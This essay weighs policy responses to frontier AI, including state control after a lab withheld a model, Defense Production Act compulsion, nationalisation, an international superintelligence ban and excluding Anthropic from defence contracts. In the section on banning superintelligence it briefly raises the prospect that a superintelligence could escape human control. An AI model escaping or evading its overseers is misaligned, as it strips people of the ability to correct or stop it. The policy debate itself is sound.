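The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a lab that withholds a model as too dangerous has "already conceded the central premise behind state control". That premise is that some capabilities matter too much for a company to launch them like any other product.

Anthropic conceded in April that somebody must control access to its model. But a company can accept this without agreeing that the government should make those decisions alone, or that it would make them well. Officials who want to overrule a company's decision to release a model need evidence about that model and its safeguards. They also need to know whether attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, because restricting one product does little if attackers can use a rival's instead.

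Such a limit may also work only briefly. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, quotes Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, open models would catch up with Mythos Preview, which was withheld in April, between October 2026 and January 2027. The Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right, but fears that permanently restricting access would concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while leaving software as vulnerable as before. It would rather spend money on faster patching, and notes that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the government's main cyber defence agency.

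The two approaches can work together, because the value of a six-month delay depends largely on whether hospitals and banks use it to repair their systems.

### Compulsion and state ownership

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use in February, is more about what the country needs than what is dangerous. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes the Act's test for a compulsory contract, which must be "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense". A warning that AI could kill everyone is almost irrelevant to that test, but proof that a model is superb at finding software flaws is highly relevant, because it shows what the military would lack without the model. The government would still have to explain why it couldn't buy from a rival company that was willing to sell.

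The act's reach is uncertain. Biden used it only to obtain information from developers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president might use the act's powers over scarce materials and facilities to reserve computing hardware for a government project, which would in effect stop anyone else from training a frontier model. She adds that experts dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

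Proposals for state ownership are vaguer. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and in June Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading labs. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Cairo Review expects the labs to stay private but come to resemble defence contractors, with compulsory reporting, security-cleared staff and an obligation to put the government first in a crisis.

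If companies are right that AI could give its owners enormous power, supporters of public control have a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but have no say over a company's board. Warnings about loss of control add little to this argument, because if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, that includes government engineers. A state that took over the labs to beat China might rush more than the companies did. A state that only bought shares would profit from the sales it was supposed to supervise.

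Hastings-Woodhouse describes what would make a government project safer, though she takes no position on whether one is a good idea. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to veto new training runs, staff could trigger an emergency pause, and leaders would remain willing to give up the race if they couldn't make the technology safe. Anyone who proposes nationalisation as a safety measure should be able to say whether the project would have these features.

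### Banning superintelligence

Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* expresses a common reaction in its title. No regulator would approve a drug whose maker saw a 10% chance that it would kill everyone, however many patients it might cure. This is a sound objection to building superintelligence on those odds, but it doesn't apply in the same way to the chatbots on sale, which the people giving the warnings mostly consider low-risk. A ban would also have to be based on the product rather than its maker's beliefs, or a careless company could escape it by never considering the danger. Newport, though, welcomes Gary Marcus's call to boycott Anthropic's and OpenAI's current consumer products, and suggests that Congress might act next.

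In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI propose an international ban on superintelligence, quoting Amodei's warnings and the 2023 statement in support. General warnings are more useful as evidence for this ban than for any other harsh measure, because nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would escape. Governments therefore have to rely on theory, the behaviour of weaker systems and informed forecasts. The companies' statements are a modest part of that evidence.

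The warnings can't show that a ban would work. The Internet Governance Project doubts that the United States, China, Russia and others would trust one another enough to stop or to let inspectors into their computing facilities. It adds that nobody could enforce a pause against a large country, and that even trying would require worldwide surveillance of computing. Leahy and Alfour propose that a ban's obligations begin only once enough countries have joined, so that none has to stop first. They would punish violators with export controls and sanctions, and they say that countries have a right to defend themselves against a state that pursues superintelligence. That provision might deter cheating, but it could also start a war.

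Leahy and Alfour oppose a US-only ban on new data centres, which they call unilateral disarmament. They also think it would fail, because developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. By one estimate they cite, OpenAI may have spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2, an early language model, while training an equivalent now costs about $73. This is a good objection to a data-centre ban, but it is also a problem for the international ban they propose, because a secret project that needs fewer chips is harder for inspectors to find. Their case therefore depends heavily on verification methods that are still under development.

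### Excluding one company

Hegseth and Emil Michael are the main advocates of excluding Anthropic. Their doubts about its reliability gave the Pentagon a reason to buy elsewhere. But officials should label a supplier a security risk only if they have evidence that distinguishes it from its competitors, such as tampering, concealed restrictions or broken agreements.

General warnings can't be evidence against one firm in particular, because the heads of several labs have given them. Disclosures about a model's capabilities seldom can be, since a loyal company might have built the same model. A disclosure could count against a firm if it revealed a weakness that rivals didn't share and the firm refused to repair. The misconduct would then be the refusal, and officials would need to show that the firm kept refusing after they had asked for a repair.
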